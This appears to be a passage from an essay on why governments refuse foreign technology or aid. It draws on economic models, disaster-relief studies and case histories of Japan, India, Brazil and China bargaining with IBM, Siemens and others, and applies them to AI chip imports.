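In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask whether a hegemon should threaten foreign companies or their government. To keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, for example, the United States can press the Dutch manufacturer ASML to stop selling them there, or press the Dutch government to restrict the sales.

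Suppose a hegemon wants an industry to give up a rival country's technology and threatens to withhold an input worth 25 to each company that refuses. Each company earns 40 from the rival's technology while all of them use it, but would earn only 20 if it kept using it after the others had stopped. A company that expects the others to comply will therefore comply too, since it would lose 20 by complying and 25 by refusing. A government deciding for the whole industry would reject the same threat, because refusing would preserve the full 40 for each company at a loss of only 25.

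But the government also cares about other industries. If a second industry of the same size earns 50 per company from the hegemon's input, the hegemon can threaten the government with a loss of 75, which is more than the 40 at stake. Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon does better to threaten companies when the rival technology depends heavily on how many others use it, and to threaten the government when the hegemon badly wants to get rid of the technology but has most of its power over other industries.

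Companies that decide separately can become more dependent than they would if they decided together, which gives a government a reason to restrict imports that its own companies want. The model does not show how well such restrictions would work, because it assumes that the government does nothing before the hegemon threatens companies.

### Infant industries and learning by doing

A government might want its own industry even if it trusted the foreign supplier. According to the infant-industry argument, a new industry may need protection until it can compete. The usual reason is that producers' costs fall as they gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. Suppose an imported chip costs 100 and a domestic one costs 150, and that the domestic cost falls by 20 percent each time the industry doubles the total number of chips it has made. The cost falls to 120 after one doubling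 and 96 after two. Without protection or a subsidy, few customers would pay 150, and the industry might never make enough chips to bring its cost below 100.

Economists object that if later profits would cover the early losses, private investors should be willing to pay for the learning themselves, unless they cannot raise the money or competitors would copy what they learned. John Stuart Mill accepted protection only if it was temporary and the industry could eventually survive without it. Charles Bastable added that the later gains had to repay the cost, and in this example a saving of 4 per chip would take a long time to repay an early premium of 50. Foreign producers also keep learning. If the imported chip costs 80 by the time the domestic one costs 96, the domestic industry still cannot compete. Protected companies also have less reason to improve, and they can lobby to keep the protection.

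Even where an industry deserves help, banning imports is an expensive way to provide it. A subsidy spreads the cost among taxpayers, while a ban makes customers pay more or use worse chips, and those customers may include the AI developers that the government most wants to succeed. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, the government should subsidise the home alternative whether or not it fears coercion, because domestic users benefit from one another's adoption, but only the fear of coercion justifies a ban. If governments followed the model, a ban would show that they feared coercion and were not just helping an industry. But a government short of money may limit imports to protect an industry because the cost does not appear in its budget.

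### Expecting future conflict

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that a government facing an economic threat also thinks about later disputes. If it expects many more conflicts with the same country, giving in means losing whatever it concedes now and entering the next dispute with fewer resources or a reputation for yielding. Drezner therefore expects adversaries to threaten each other often but win little, and allies to make fewer threats but win larger concessions.

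Drezner opens with the examples of Iraq and Israel. The United Nations sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, yet it did not give up any Kuwaiti territory until the American-led coalition used force. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building, and the following year a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements. The two cases differed in many other ways, including Israel's change of government, so the comparison cannot establish his theory. He also tests it with statistics and with case studies of Russia's relations with its neighbours and American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation in Korea.

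Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end with a threat alone, because a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to do so before they begin. Studies of imposed sanctions will therefore miss most successes. A country that depends on a foreign supplier may be giving up more than the record of sanctions suggests.

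These works are about threats, but they also help explain why a government might refuse an offer. If the government expects conflict with the supplier, it should expect more threats and more harm from giving in to them. A chip worth buying from an ally could therefore be a bad purchase from a rival at the same price.

### A simple rule for accepting an offer

A rough rule brings these considerations together. It is a simplification for illustration and does not come from any of the models above. A state should accept an offer if

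V > pL + D,

where V is the value of the offer after paying for it, p is the chance that the supplier will cut the state off, L is the cost of a cut-off, and D is the harm to domestic industry. L can be larger than V, because a state that loses its supply also has to replace everything it built around the product.

Suppose the technology is worth 100 to the state (V), the probability of a cut-off is 0.3 (p), a cut-off would cause a loss of 200 (L), and acceptance would cause 50 in harm to domestic industry (D). The expected loss from a cut-off is 0.3 × 200 = 60, and the harm to domestic industry brings the total to 110. The state refuses because 110 exceeds 100.

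This refusal is strategic but is not a bargaining move, because the state would refuse even if it knew that no better offer would come. A state holding out for a discount would accept the present offer if it believed that offer was final.

A slightly better price may not change the decision. A discount worth 5 raises V to 105, which is still less than the total cost of 110. Reducing the chance of a cut-off from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the total cost to 90, which is less than the original V of 100, so the state would accept at the original price.

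A larger discount can give the state a stronger reason to refuse. Suppose the seller cuts the price by 15, and the cheaper imports take so many customers from domestic producers that D rises from 50 to 70. The offer is now worth 115, but accepting it would cost 130, a larger shortfall than before. The rule treats V, L and D as separate numbers, but in practice a low price can change all three by making the country rely more on the foreign product.

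## Experiments and statistics on governments that refuse offers

Carnegie and Dolan looked at 66 natural disasters between 2004 and 2012 that had each killed at least 300 people, and found that governments had rejected international help in 32 of them. Disaster relief gives researchers many refusals to compare, which the chip trade does not. Governments that weighed only an offer's value, the risk of a cut-off and the harm to domestic industry would almost never refuse relief, because it is usually free, people use it up within months, and few countries have a relief industry to protect.

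### Refusing help to look self-sufficient

In Carnegie and Dolan's model, some governments that need help refuse it, copying competent governments that can cope alone. Foreign observers, such as heads of state, investors and newspaper readers, want to respect only competent governments but often cannot tell which ones are competent. A government that refuses help it needs loses the aid, has to hide its failures and risks exposure.

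Imitation works only if observers already think the government is probably competent. Suppose observers respect any government they consider more likely than not to be competent, and that ten governments look alike from abroad. If eight are competent and all ten refuse, observers will respect all ten, because each has an 80% chance of being competent. Observers learn nothing new from the refusals, but the two needy governments avoid revealing their need. If only two are competent, refusals by all ten would convince nobody, and the needy governments would do better to take the aid.

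Carnegie and Dolan tested whether refusing help raises a country's standing in a May 2016 experiment with 756 Americans, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Everyone read about the damage from a 2005 earthquake in India. A randomly chosen group also read that India had not asked for outside help and had announced that it did not need any. That group rated India's international status 3.6 points higher than the others did on a scale from 1 to 100, or 3.3 points higher after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Based on its standard error, the first estimate has a plausible range of about 0.4 to 6.7 points. For comparison, men rated India about nine points higher than women did.

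The evidence on confidence is firmer. Respondents who read about the refusal were 0.7 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that India could handle the disaster. Carnegie and Dolan estimate that this confidence could account for two thirds of the rise in status, though they are cautious about the figure.

Refusal did not raise status when respondents read about an unnamed country instead of India, or when the respondents were Indian. Carnegie and Dolan think refusal impresses only people who find self-sufficiency plausible. In their view, an unnamed country might arouse suspicion, and Indians knew too much about their own government. This fits the model, but a small effect that appears in one test out of three could also be due to chance or specific to how Americans see India. Carnegie and Dolan also expected educated Americans to react more strongly, but if anything they reacted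 less strongly.

India's rank did not rise when respondents ranked it alongside six other countries. Ferry and O'Brien-Udry (2023), in *The possibilities and limits of international status*, reanalysed the data and found that no other country's rank changed either. In their own experiment, 1,176 Americans rated how respected various countries were, some of them after reading that another country was sending medical supplies to the United States. Indian aid raised India's rating by 8.4 points out of 100 and Chinese aid raised China's by 6.6, but neither changed any ranks. Giving aid may therefore do more for a country's standing than refusing it, although the two experiments asked different questions of different samples. After the 2004 tsunami, India both turned down help and sent $25 million to Sri Lanka, so the refusal alone may not explain the press reports of its rising image.

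### Which governments refuse

Carnegie and Dolan also checked whether governments refuse when the model predicts they will. They measured a government's ability to respond by dividing its country's GDP by the number of people the disaster killed, and its desire for status by its military spending. Governments that scored higher on either measure were more likely to refuse. The result for ability held in every version of the analysis, but the result for military spending was not statistically significant in one. Dividing by deaths makes a government that handles a disaster badly look less able than it was, but the result also held with GDP alone.

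These data fit poorly with two rival explanations, that governments refuse aid because they lack the officials to handle it or because they want to keep foreigners out. Such governments tend to be poor, yet the poorer states refused less often. Myanmar was an exception. After a cyclone in 2008, its rulers feared that accepting aid would make an invasion more likely. They eventually let in a limited amount but insisted on controlling its distribution.

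*Rejecting the gift horse* counts partial as well as complete refusals of aid. It found that autocracies were no more likely to refuse than democracies, but that states that had recently gone through a political transition were especially likely to refuse publicly and insist they could manage. In one of Carnegie and Dolan's regressions, though, more democratic states were more likely to accept. That regression covered only 56 disasters, and the two studies cover different years and kinds of refusal, so the disagreement may not mean much. New regimes may refuse because they have more to prove, which would fit a status motive, but the audience may be their own citizens.

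*Voter reaction to the government's refusal of natural disaster assistance* (Kiratli and Aytaç, 2024) reports survey experiments in Turkey and India, two middle-income countries with geopolitical ambitions that had recently refused foreign help. Respondents rated their government's performance higher when it accepted help, but the difference came entirely from opposition voters. The government's own voters supported it whatever it decided, and it made little difference which country had offered the help. A leader who depends on loyal supporters therefore has little to gain or lose at home by refusing. If those supporters would forgive a change of mind just as readily, a public refusal would also do little to stop the leader from accepting later.

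### States too poor to look self-sufficient

Carnegie and Dolan's model cannot explain why a government would forgo aid that everyone knows it needs. Grossman studied such governments using 564 floods and droughts in lower-income countries from 1989 to 2019 that each affected at least 1 percent of the population. Governments asked for humanitarian aid after only 27 percent of these disasters.

Grossman expected more requests after floods than after droughts, because donors do not blame a government for a sudden flood but expect a competent one to prevent the worst of a drought. In the raw data, governments made requests after 28 percent of floods and 25 percent of droughts. The gap grows to 12 percentage points after adjustment for country and year, and to 15 with further controls. The controls probably matter because the droughts hit poorer countries and affected a larger share of their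 people, which on its own would have led to more requests after droughts. If these governments had wanted to look self-sufficient, they should have made fewer requests after floods, when a claim to be coping is easier to believe.

These governments probably receive less aid because they stay silent. The United States was 18 percentage points more likely to offer relief when a government had requested it. By staying silent, they hope to protect their access to development aid. In Niger, 80 percent of the officials Grossman surveyed wanted donors to increase development aid rather than humanitarian aid. A former governor there complained that donors had paid a non-governmental organisation to map where displaced people were living. The maps were on a server outside Niger, and the knowledge would leave with the organisation.

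The evidence that asking for help damages a government's reputation is mixed. Economic risk ratings fell by almost 7 points out of 100 when governments both declared an emergency and requested aid after a drought, but a request alone made no significant difference. Grossman also does not claim that the governments that kept quiet got more development aid. The data cover requests rather than offers, so some of these governments may never have been offered help.

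### Technology as the price of entering a market

A government can also keep foreign companies out of its market unless they share their technology, a policy economists call quid pro quo. China applied it to foreign carmakers for decades by letting them build cars there only through joint ventures in which they could own no more than half.

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, estimated the effects of China's quid pro quo policy by adding it to an economic model of several countries that invest in one another. They focused on technology capital, which is know-how that a company can use in many places at once, such as research results. They used evidence from Chinese patents to set the terms of the model's technology deals. The model matched actual investment flows much better with the policy included, and it implied large welfare gains for China and losses for the countries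 whose companies invested there. The size of these gains and losses depends on the model's assumptions about how much technology changed hands. Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, argues that the policy hurts companies in the short term and technology investment worldwide in the long term.

In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) looked for the transferred know-how using malfunction rates and drivers' ratings for nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. The malfunction rates of Chinese companies' own models fell by more than 75 percent over the period. In 2001 these models had 65 percent more malfunctions than joint ventures' models, but by 2014 the gap had narrowed to 33 percent.

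To find out how much the joint ventures had contributed, Bai and colleagues checked whether Chinese companies' own cars had the same strengths as the cars they made with foreign partners. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with First Auto Works makes fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese partners were learning from the ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have relatively good engines and First Auto Works' own cars should use relatively little fuel. By comparing the cars this way, the researchers avoided crediting the ventures with improvements that every Chinese carmaker was making.

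Bai and colleagues found this pattern across the industry, but the effect was small. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese companies' models did. They calculate that such learning accounted for 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in the partners' own models. The pattern also held for ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew too little about passenger cars to choose partners for particular strengths.

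An earlier version of the study, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), estimated that, compared with unrestricted foreign investment, the policy raised the sales of the Chinese partners' own models by 0.9 to 3.9 percent between 2007 and 2014, and their profits by 1.0 to 3.5 percent.

These modest figures are consistent with the large gains that Holmes and colleagues found. Their model covers the whole economy, whereas the car study measures only what Chinese companies learned from being partners, beyond what any Chinese carmaker could learn from having foreign companies in the country. Xiao Ma and Yiran Zhang tried to estimate more broadly how much foreign companies' knowledge had added to China's stock of technology. According to a summary by ITIF (2024), an American technology think tank, they used data on more than 270,000 firms with a foreign investor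 between 2000 and 2015.

China's limit on foreign ownership may also have done China some harm. Bai and colleagues note that foreign companies may be more willing to bring in advanced technology when they own a majority of the business and can protect their knowledge. China lifted the limit for carmakers in 2022, and they expect this not to hold back domestic companies much, because the quality gap had already narrowed so much.

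### Applying the findings to AI chips

Status is probably a weaker motive for refusing chips than for refusing relief, because governments pay for chips, and buying something suggests less need than accepting it as a gift. Ferry and O'Brien-Udry recount that when the American government drew criticism in April 2020 for accepting a planeload of medical equipment from Russia, the State Department later explained that it had bought the equipment. Beijing also let in some H200s and said little in public about its limits on them, whereas a government that wanted to look self-sufficient would have refused them all and publicized the refusal.

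The condition that self-sufficiency must be believable may apply better to AI. China has its own chipmakers, so other countries might believe it can manage without Nvidia. A country with no chip industry would convince few people that it was self-sufficient by refusing free computing power. If it refused anyway, Grossman's findings suggest it may have been hoping for another form of help, such as its own data centre instead of access to one abroad. Carnegie and Dolan suggest that donors can make help easier to accept by giving it quietly, which might also work for gifts of computing power.

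The statistics on refusals of relief do not show how often governments turn down technology because they fear depending on a supplier that could cut them off. Food and tents meet a temporary need, but a company that buys AI chips builds its software and data centres around them and may need the same supplier for years. Relief is also more urgent. People may die if a government haggles over it for a month, while the same delay over chips means a loss of computing power, so a government can more easily hold out for better terms on chips.

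The results for cars depend on production inside China. Bai and colleagues found that know-how spread more when workers moved between companies and when companies shared parts suppliers. China would get neither from importing finished chips. Its first car ventures also passed on little technology, because they mostly assembled kits of imported parts. In 1994 the government banned the kits and required local parts and research centres. To gain as much from letting in Nvidia's chips, Beijing would have to persuade Nvidia to design or make some of them in China, and Washington could use export controls to prevent that.

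### Looking for bargaining in the data

To tell whether a refusal was a bargaining move, a researcher needs to know what the other side offered before and after it. Carnegie and Dolan could not get this from the statistics on disaster aid, which do not separate the amounts offered from the amounts accepted. Five governments in their data refused help and later took it, including Chile's in 2010 and Pakistan's in 2011 and 2012. Carnegie and Dolan see these as failed attempts to cope alone. They are probably right, but without a record of the offers they cannot rule out that one of the five governments was waiting for better terms. The car study covers only companies that accepted China's terms and leaves out any that stayed away.

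Luongo's *Playing Hard to Get* (2024) studies bargaining more directly. It models a donor that wants a poorer country to adopt a policy but does not know whether the country would adopt it anyway. Suppose the policy is worth 100 to the donor. A government that dislikes the policy would adopt it for 40 in aid, while one that likes it would adopt it for nothing but can pretend to dislike it. If every government claims to dislike the policy and the donor thinks half are pretending, paying 40 leaves the donor with 60. Paying nothing gets the donor the policy half the time, which is worth 50 on average, so the donor pays. If the donor thinks 70 percent are pretending, paying nothing is worth 70 on average, so the donor refuses to pay.

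Luongo tested the idea with votes in the United Nations General Assembly, where a government loses little by withholding support from the United States. Poor American allies that more often abstained or missed votes later received more aid from the United States and from international institutions it dominates. The increase was smaller for allies whose foreign policies were closer to Washington's.

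The result is a correlation, and some of these allies may really have disagreed with Washington and needed more persuading. Withholding a vote is also different from turning down an offer. Pretending is worthwhile in Luongo's model because those who do it give up little, but a government that pretends not to want advanced chips has to do without them while it pretends.

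## Industrial technology in Japan, India, Brazil and China: case histories

Case histories sometimes record offers that the statistics leave out. In the late 1950s Japan blocked payments to IBM, the leading American computer maker, until IBM agreed to license its patents. India demanded a share of IBM's local business in the 1970s, and IBM left. Brazil closed its market for small computers to foreign companies. In 2004 China rejected a bid from Germany's Siemens to supply high-speed trains, then bought Siemens trains the following year.

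### Japan: royalties in exchange for patents

IBM already had a subsidiary in Japan when the government began to bargain with it, but the government could control the money that the subsidiary sent home. A 1949 law on foreign exchange stopped IBM Japan from paying its parent company for patents and technical help, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020). In 1956 IBM Japan planned an agreement that would make these payments legal, but the agreement needed official approval. The government withheld unconditional approval because Japan was by then trying to build its own computer industry and IBM would not license its basic patents to Japanese manufacturers.

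The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) mediated between IBM and the manufacturers. In October 1960 it accepted IBM's counterproposal in full, and IBM agreed to license the patents. Eight companies, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, had initialled agreements by November. They could use IBM's current and future patents for five years, in return for royalties of 5 percent on machines and 1 percent on components. In December the government approved the payments from IBM Japan to its parent.

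Both sides got something they wanted, and the delay probably hurt IBM more than it hurt Japan's computer users. IBM kept selling machines in Japan during the talks but could not send the royalties home. On the Japanese side, the delay mostly hurt manufacturers, because they had no right to use the patents.

Texas Instruments, an early chipmaker, had no pre-war business in Japan and had to negotiate its entry. According to an account on SemiWiki by Wally Rhines, a chip industry veteran, American newcomers could enter only through a joint venture with a Japanese majority owner, which Texas Instruments did not want. It used its patents to win permission for a venture with Sony. Rhines describes Texas Instruments as the side applying pressure, although the case is usually told as one of MITI, Japan's trade ministry, extracting licences from a foreign company. He dates the venture to 1964, while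 JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, dates the company's presence in Japan from 1968.

Japan did not grant Texas Instruments a patent on its main invention, the basic chip, until 1989, more than 30 years after the company developed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Grants Chip Patent to Texas Instruments* (1989) reported that analysts expected the patent to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

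The licences were only one part of Japan's policy. Anchordoguy's *Computers, Inc* describes how the government also restricted imports, funded joint research and helped set up a company that bore the cost of renting Japanese computers to customers. Japan went from relying on IBM and other foreign suppliers in the late 1950s to exporting large computers, although its companies had more trouble with software. The government fully opened the chip market in 1974 under American pressure. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Japanese electronics companies were turning to domestic chips at about that time, so opening the market probably did Japan less harm than it would have a decade earlier.

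### India: an ownership demand that IBM would not meet

IBM had operated in India since 1952, mainly leasing out second-hand computers that it reconditioned in Bombay. *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) reports that IBM had 70 percent of the market for office machines by the early 1970s. The government had asked IBM in 1966 and 1968 to share ownership of the business with Indians. IBM replied in 1968 that it would leave India rather than do so, and the government backed down.

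A law that took effect in 1974 limited most foreign companies to 40 percent of their Indian subsidiaries, with exceptions for advanced technology and exports. IBM made two improved offers to avoid the limit. It first offered to manufacture more for export and to give technical help to India's computing programmes. In April 1976 it offered to divide its business, reducing its share of the data centres to 40 percent while keeping full ownership of a company that would export and supply computers. India rejected the second offer in November 1977, and IBM closed its operations the following May.

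India's other suppliers gave way. The British company ICL cut its ownership share to 40 percent after hard negotiations. Burroughs, an American company that had wanted full ownership, formed a joint venture with India's Tata group in 1977. IBM had more to lose from conceding than from leaving. It earned only 0.07 percent of its net income in India, and Nigeria and Indonesia, which were making similar demands, would have noticed a concession.

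Grieco (1982), in *Between dependency and autonomy*, used the dispute to test two theories of how poorer countries deal with multinational companies. Dependency theorists, who drew on Marxism, expected these countries to remain subordinate. The bargaining school expected their position to improve as they gained skills and alternatives. Grieco concludes that the bargaining school explains India better. In the 1970s more companies were competing to sell computers, and cheap components from many suppliers let Indian engineers design small machines of their own, so IBM's threat to leave gave it less leverage in 1977 than in 1968.

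Grieco's figures, which Negandhi and Palia reproduce, also show Indian companies taking over the market. IBM supplied 73 percent of the computers installed between 1967 and 1972, while two Indian companies, Hindustan Computers and DCM, supplied 68 percent of those installed between 1978 and 1980. But these shares are based on the number of machines, regardless of size. Negandhi and Palia also give very different totals for IBM, with 143 systems since 1960 in the data behind these shares and nearly 1,000 since 1952 elsewhere.

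Grieco also measured the delay between a computer model's American launch and its arrival in India. It averaged 8.3 years in 1967–1972, 3.7 years in 1973–1977 and 2.6 years in 1978–1980. Most of the improvement therefore came before IBM left, and much of it came from importing newer machines. Negandhi and Palia note that memory also became cheaper in Indian computers than in the IBM models, but they compare an Indian machine of 1975 with an American one of 1965, and memory was getting cheaper everywhere during that time.

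India relaxed its import rules in November 1984, and IBM soon won contracts with the railways and the oil and gas industry. According to *Making Electronics in India* (Mistree, 2019), software exports grew by about a third each year from 1990. That growth is hard to credit to the refusal of 1977, because it came after the rules were relaxed.

### Brazil: a market reserved for domestic companies

Brazil wanted to make small computers itself rather than get better terms from foreign makers. Its military government began protecting domestic producers in 1977. Foreign companies such as IBM and Burroughs could still build large computers in Brazil, but the government shut them out of microcomputers (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993, *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*). In 1984 Congress passed an informatics law that gave this "market reserve" a legal basis for eight years (Seward,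 *The Trajectory of Brazilian State Autonomy III*).

Brazilian companies took apart American designs and sold copies of Apple and IBM machines. SUNS (1986) reported that annual computer sales grew from $200 million in 1978 to $2.3 billion in the mid-1980s, while the American share fell from 95 to 50 percent.

Washington had complained about the policy since 1983. In September 1985 President Reagan opened a case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. The Los Angeles Times article *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* lists the main American objections as obstacles to joint ventures, limits on buying foreign technology, arbitrary enforcement and software piracy. Brazilian shoes and clothing were among the likely targets for retaliation.

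An American record of the talks, released by the CIA, describes Brazilian negotiators as polite but unwilling to change the law. They did say the government had no present intention of reserving other industries or extending the reserve beyond 1992. Reagan ruled the policy unreasonable in October 1986 but suspended parts of the case after Brazil promised to apply the law more flexibly. In a June 1987 statement (Reagan Library, 1987), his administration said Brazil had made significant improvements but had not fully met any of the American concerns.

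The dispute resumed that November, when Reagan accused Brazil of continuing unfair practices (Reagan Library, 1987). The United States threatened to restrict Brazilian exports over the closed software market, then waited for a new Brazilian law. U.S. officials disliked the law's vagueness but postponed the restrictions in 1988. They thought the old rules had cost U.S. companies about $400 million a year in sales, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Postpones Curbs on Trade With Brazil*. The threats changed how Brazil treated software and administered its rules, but Brazil kept its market reserve on hardware.

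The reserve lost its support inside Brazil. Seward recounts in *The Trajectory of Brazilian State Autonomy IV* that companies that invested in research fell behind others that smuggled parts or copied foreign designs. Even Colonel Edison Dytz, an architect of the 1984 law, turned against the policy. During his presidential campaign, Fernando Collor promised to dismantle it, and he began doing so when he took office in 1990.

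Brazilian buyers paid heavily for domestic microcomputers. Luzio and Greenstein compared the prices and features of 513 Brazilian models with those of American machines. A similar computer cost 70 to 100 percent more in Brazil, and Brazilian producers were three to five years behind. In their 1995 study, they put the loss to buyers at nearly 20 percent of spending on domestic microcomputers, down from a third in their 1993 draft.

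### China: Siemens loses a tender and returns

China decided in 2003 that its own companies could not yet build the high-speed trains it wanted. In June 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited bids for trains that could run at 200 kilometres per hour. Foreign bidders had to sign technology-transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers in advance, and the finished trains would carry a Chinese brand, according to Barrett's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (2014).

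Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train, roughly €35 million at the time, plus €390 million for the technology. It also left up to 50 items in the tender unanswered. Barrett takes these figures from 2010 coverage by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which had reason to make the ministry look like a shrewd negotiator. The rejection itself is well documented. DW's *Germany Loses out in Chinese Railway Upgrade* (2004) reported in August that the ministry had accepted no German bids.

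The winners charged much less. The Japanese company Kawasaki agreed to supply 60 trains for 9.3 billion yuan, or 155 million each. According to Lin, Qin and Xie's *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (2016), Kawasaki transferred technology worth 0.6 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Siemens had reportedly asked. Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006) values the French company's order for 60 trains at €620 million, about €10 million each. The Canadian company Bombardier and its partners received about €560 million for 40 trains, or €14 million each. These trains were slower than the one Siemens had offered, so overpricing does not explain all of the difference.

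Siemens came back in 2005, when China wanted faster trains. According to Xinhua, the company lowered its prices and agreed to a comprehensive transfer of technology. That November it signed a contract for 60 trains worth €1.3 billion, according to Railway Gazette, or about €22 million per train. If this figure covers the same things as the earlier bid, it was more than a third lower. However, only the first three trains came from Germany, and the Chinese manufacturer Tangshan was to build the other 57. Bloomberg, quoted by China Digital Times, valued the contract at €669 million, which was probably Siemens's share. It is unclear how much of that paid for technology.

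China could still buy trains while it waited for Siemens to reconsider, because the ministry had other suppliers and took care to keep them. When two Japanese companies refused to sell their technology, the ministry opened talks with Kawasaki. It also ignored an online campaign to boycott Japanese trains, since excluding Japan would have weakened competition among the bidders.

The suppliers earned less from later orders. In 2009 Siemens received €750 million for its part in building 100 trains, according to DW's *Full Speed Ahead* (2009). That is €7.5 million per train, compared with about €11 million under the 2005 contract. Kawasaki's partner ended their cooperation in 2008 and started making its own versions of the trains. Kawasaki accused the Chinese of patent theft and believed the contract barred them from exporting its technology. The ministry replied that Chinese engineers had made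 the trains distinctively Chinese.

The two Chinese manufacturers have since merged into CRRC. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) describes huge subsidies that helped CRRC expand at home and abroad, and argues that China's policy damages innovation worldwide by taking sales from the few foreign companies that can afford long-term research. In Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology*, a former executive of Taiwan's high-speed railway said that China had built its network too quickly and had many faults to fix. Chinese manufacturers kept buying some foreign parts. Railway Gazette reported that a later order brought the number of Siemens-derived trains to 400, and that Germany's Knorr-Bremse would supply brakes and doors.

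### When refusal brought better terms

Japan and China accepted the technology once the terms improved, so their refusals meet the test for a bargaining tactic. India rejected two improved offers from IBM because neither gave it the ownership it wanted. Brazil set no terms on which foreign companies could enter its reserved market, so its refusal was not a bargaining tactic, though it was strategic because the government hoped to build an industry.

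A large market gives a government leverage if it is willing to trade access for technology. China's railway ministry was planning a national network and could offer Siemens dozens of orders. Brazil's computer market was also valuable, but the government was keeping it for Brazilian companies. India had much less to offer IBM. It also mattered how much a government asked for, because IBM could satisfy Japan by licensing patents, while India required it to give up control of a subsidiary.

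Competition among suppliers helped China get a lower price and India find willing partners. Japan had no other source for IBM's patents but still obtained them, because IBM needed the Japanese government's approval for something else. A government that controls a supplier's royalties, taxes or permits may therefore be able to bargain even with a monopolist.

Better terms are worth little to a country that cannot use the technology it gets. A patent licence gives a company permission to use an invention but does not provide the skills to make it. Japan's licences were valuable because companies such as Hitachi and NEC could already build complex electronics. China's rail contracts included blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training, but not the principles behind the designs, so engineers learned "the how but not the why", as Lin and colleagues write. In 2008 China's science ministry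 put nearly 10 billion yuan into research on faster trains, involving 25 universities and 51 laboratories and engineering centres.

Brazil had engineers capable of copying a personal computer. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, stresses the scientific training behind the country's computer industry, while many other writers explained the industry mainly by politics. But Brazil lacked a competitive supply of parts. The government made manufacturers buy domestic components, some of which cost two to five times the world price.

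Suppliers had little power to retaliate on their own. IBM could only threaten to leave India, and China could buy elsewhere anything Siemens withheld. Governments could do more, because they could link disputes over computers to unrelated exports such as shoes. But Washington spent three years on its case against Brazil without ending the hardware reserve. It still uses the same law, and in July 2026 the Government of Brazil responded to a new American case on digital trade and electronic payments in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026).

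Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. China, for example, had a large market, several suppliers, capable manufacturers and little to fear from retaliation at the same time.

### The case against protected industries, and the replies

Brazil's microcomputer makers failed the tests that Mill and Bastable set for infant industries. Their products improved quickly, often about as fast as foreign ones, but they started behind and never caught up. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 4.6 percent per quarter before 1990 and 15 percent afterwards, which suggests that protection had let companies charge more than they needed to, though exchange-rate policy distorted the figures in both periods. After the market reserve ended, some manufacturers declined rapidly and others formed joint ventures with foreign companies. Batista (2010) reaches a similarly harsh conclusion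 in *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* by comparing Brazil's exports with those of other emerging economies.

The 20 percent loss counts only what buyers gave up. It leaves out the profits of Brazilian companies and the skills of the people they trained, so defenders of the policy can fairly object to using it as a measure of the total cost. But many engineers lost their jobs when the market opened, and those who stayed in the industry often became sales representatives for the new joint ventures, so the country may not have kept much of the benefit.

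Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* uses theories of how governments bargain with multinational companies to examine the two countries' efforts to build computer industries. A government can succeed at bargaining but fail the economists' test if it wins better terms from foreigners and still ends up with an expensive industry.

Japan is the usual counterexample to the claim that protection always fails. Anchordoguy attributes much of Japan's success to strong competition among domestic companies, which kept them from becoming complacent under protection. But about ten large producers shared most of Brazil's legal market, so domestic competition cannot be the whole explanation. Brazil's producers sold almost entirely to big companies and public agencies that could not easily evade the import ban. Individual buyers mostly turned to smugglers, who by one estimate supplied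 65 percent of all personal computers by 1991. Unlike Brazil's producers, which did not export, Japan's also had to win customers abroad.

### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when the cases people study differ systematically from the cases they leave out. Suppose 100 governments refuse a technology to get better terms, and 20 succeed. If historians write about 15 of the successes but only 4 of the failures, a reader will find 19 cases and conclude that refusal works about 79 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent. Nobody has a full list of such refusals, so the real numbers are unknown.

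MITI's deal with IBM naturally interests historians because Japan later became a computer exporter. A similar deal in a country whose industry then collapsed would probably have attracted less interest. Spectacular failures can also become famous, and Brazil's now appears in an economics textbook, in Macmillan's *Computer Prices in the United States and Brazil, 1982–1992*. The cases most likely to be overlooked are refusals that changed little and demands that a government considered but never made because it expected the supplier to walk away.

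The choice of industry also introduces bias. Lin and colleagues point out that companies receiving foreign technology usually already have considerable skills, and that foreign investors prefer sectors likely to grow anyway. A country may therefore do well after winning a technology transfer without the transfer being the cause. They consider China's railways a better test than most because the minister decided on the transfers abruptly, to relieve crowded lines. But the cities that received the technology were already larger and more innovative than others. Lin and colleagues can adjust for this when estimating the technology's effect on Chinese patenting, but their method does not show whether rejecting Siemens brought a better deal.

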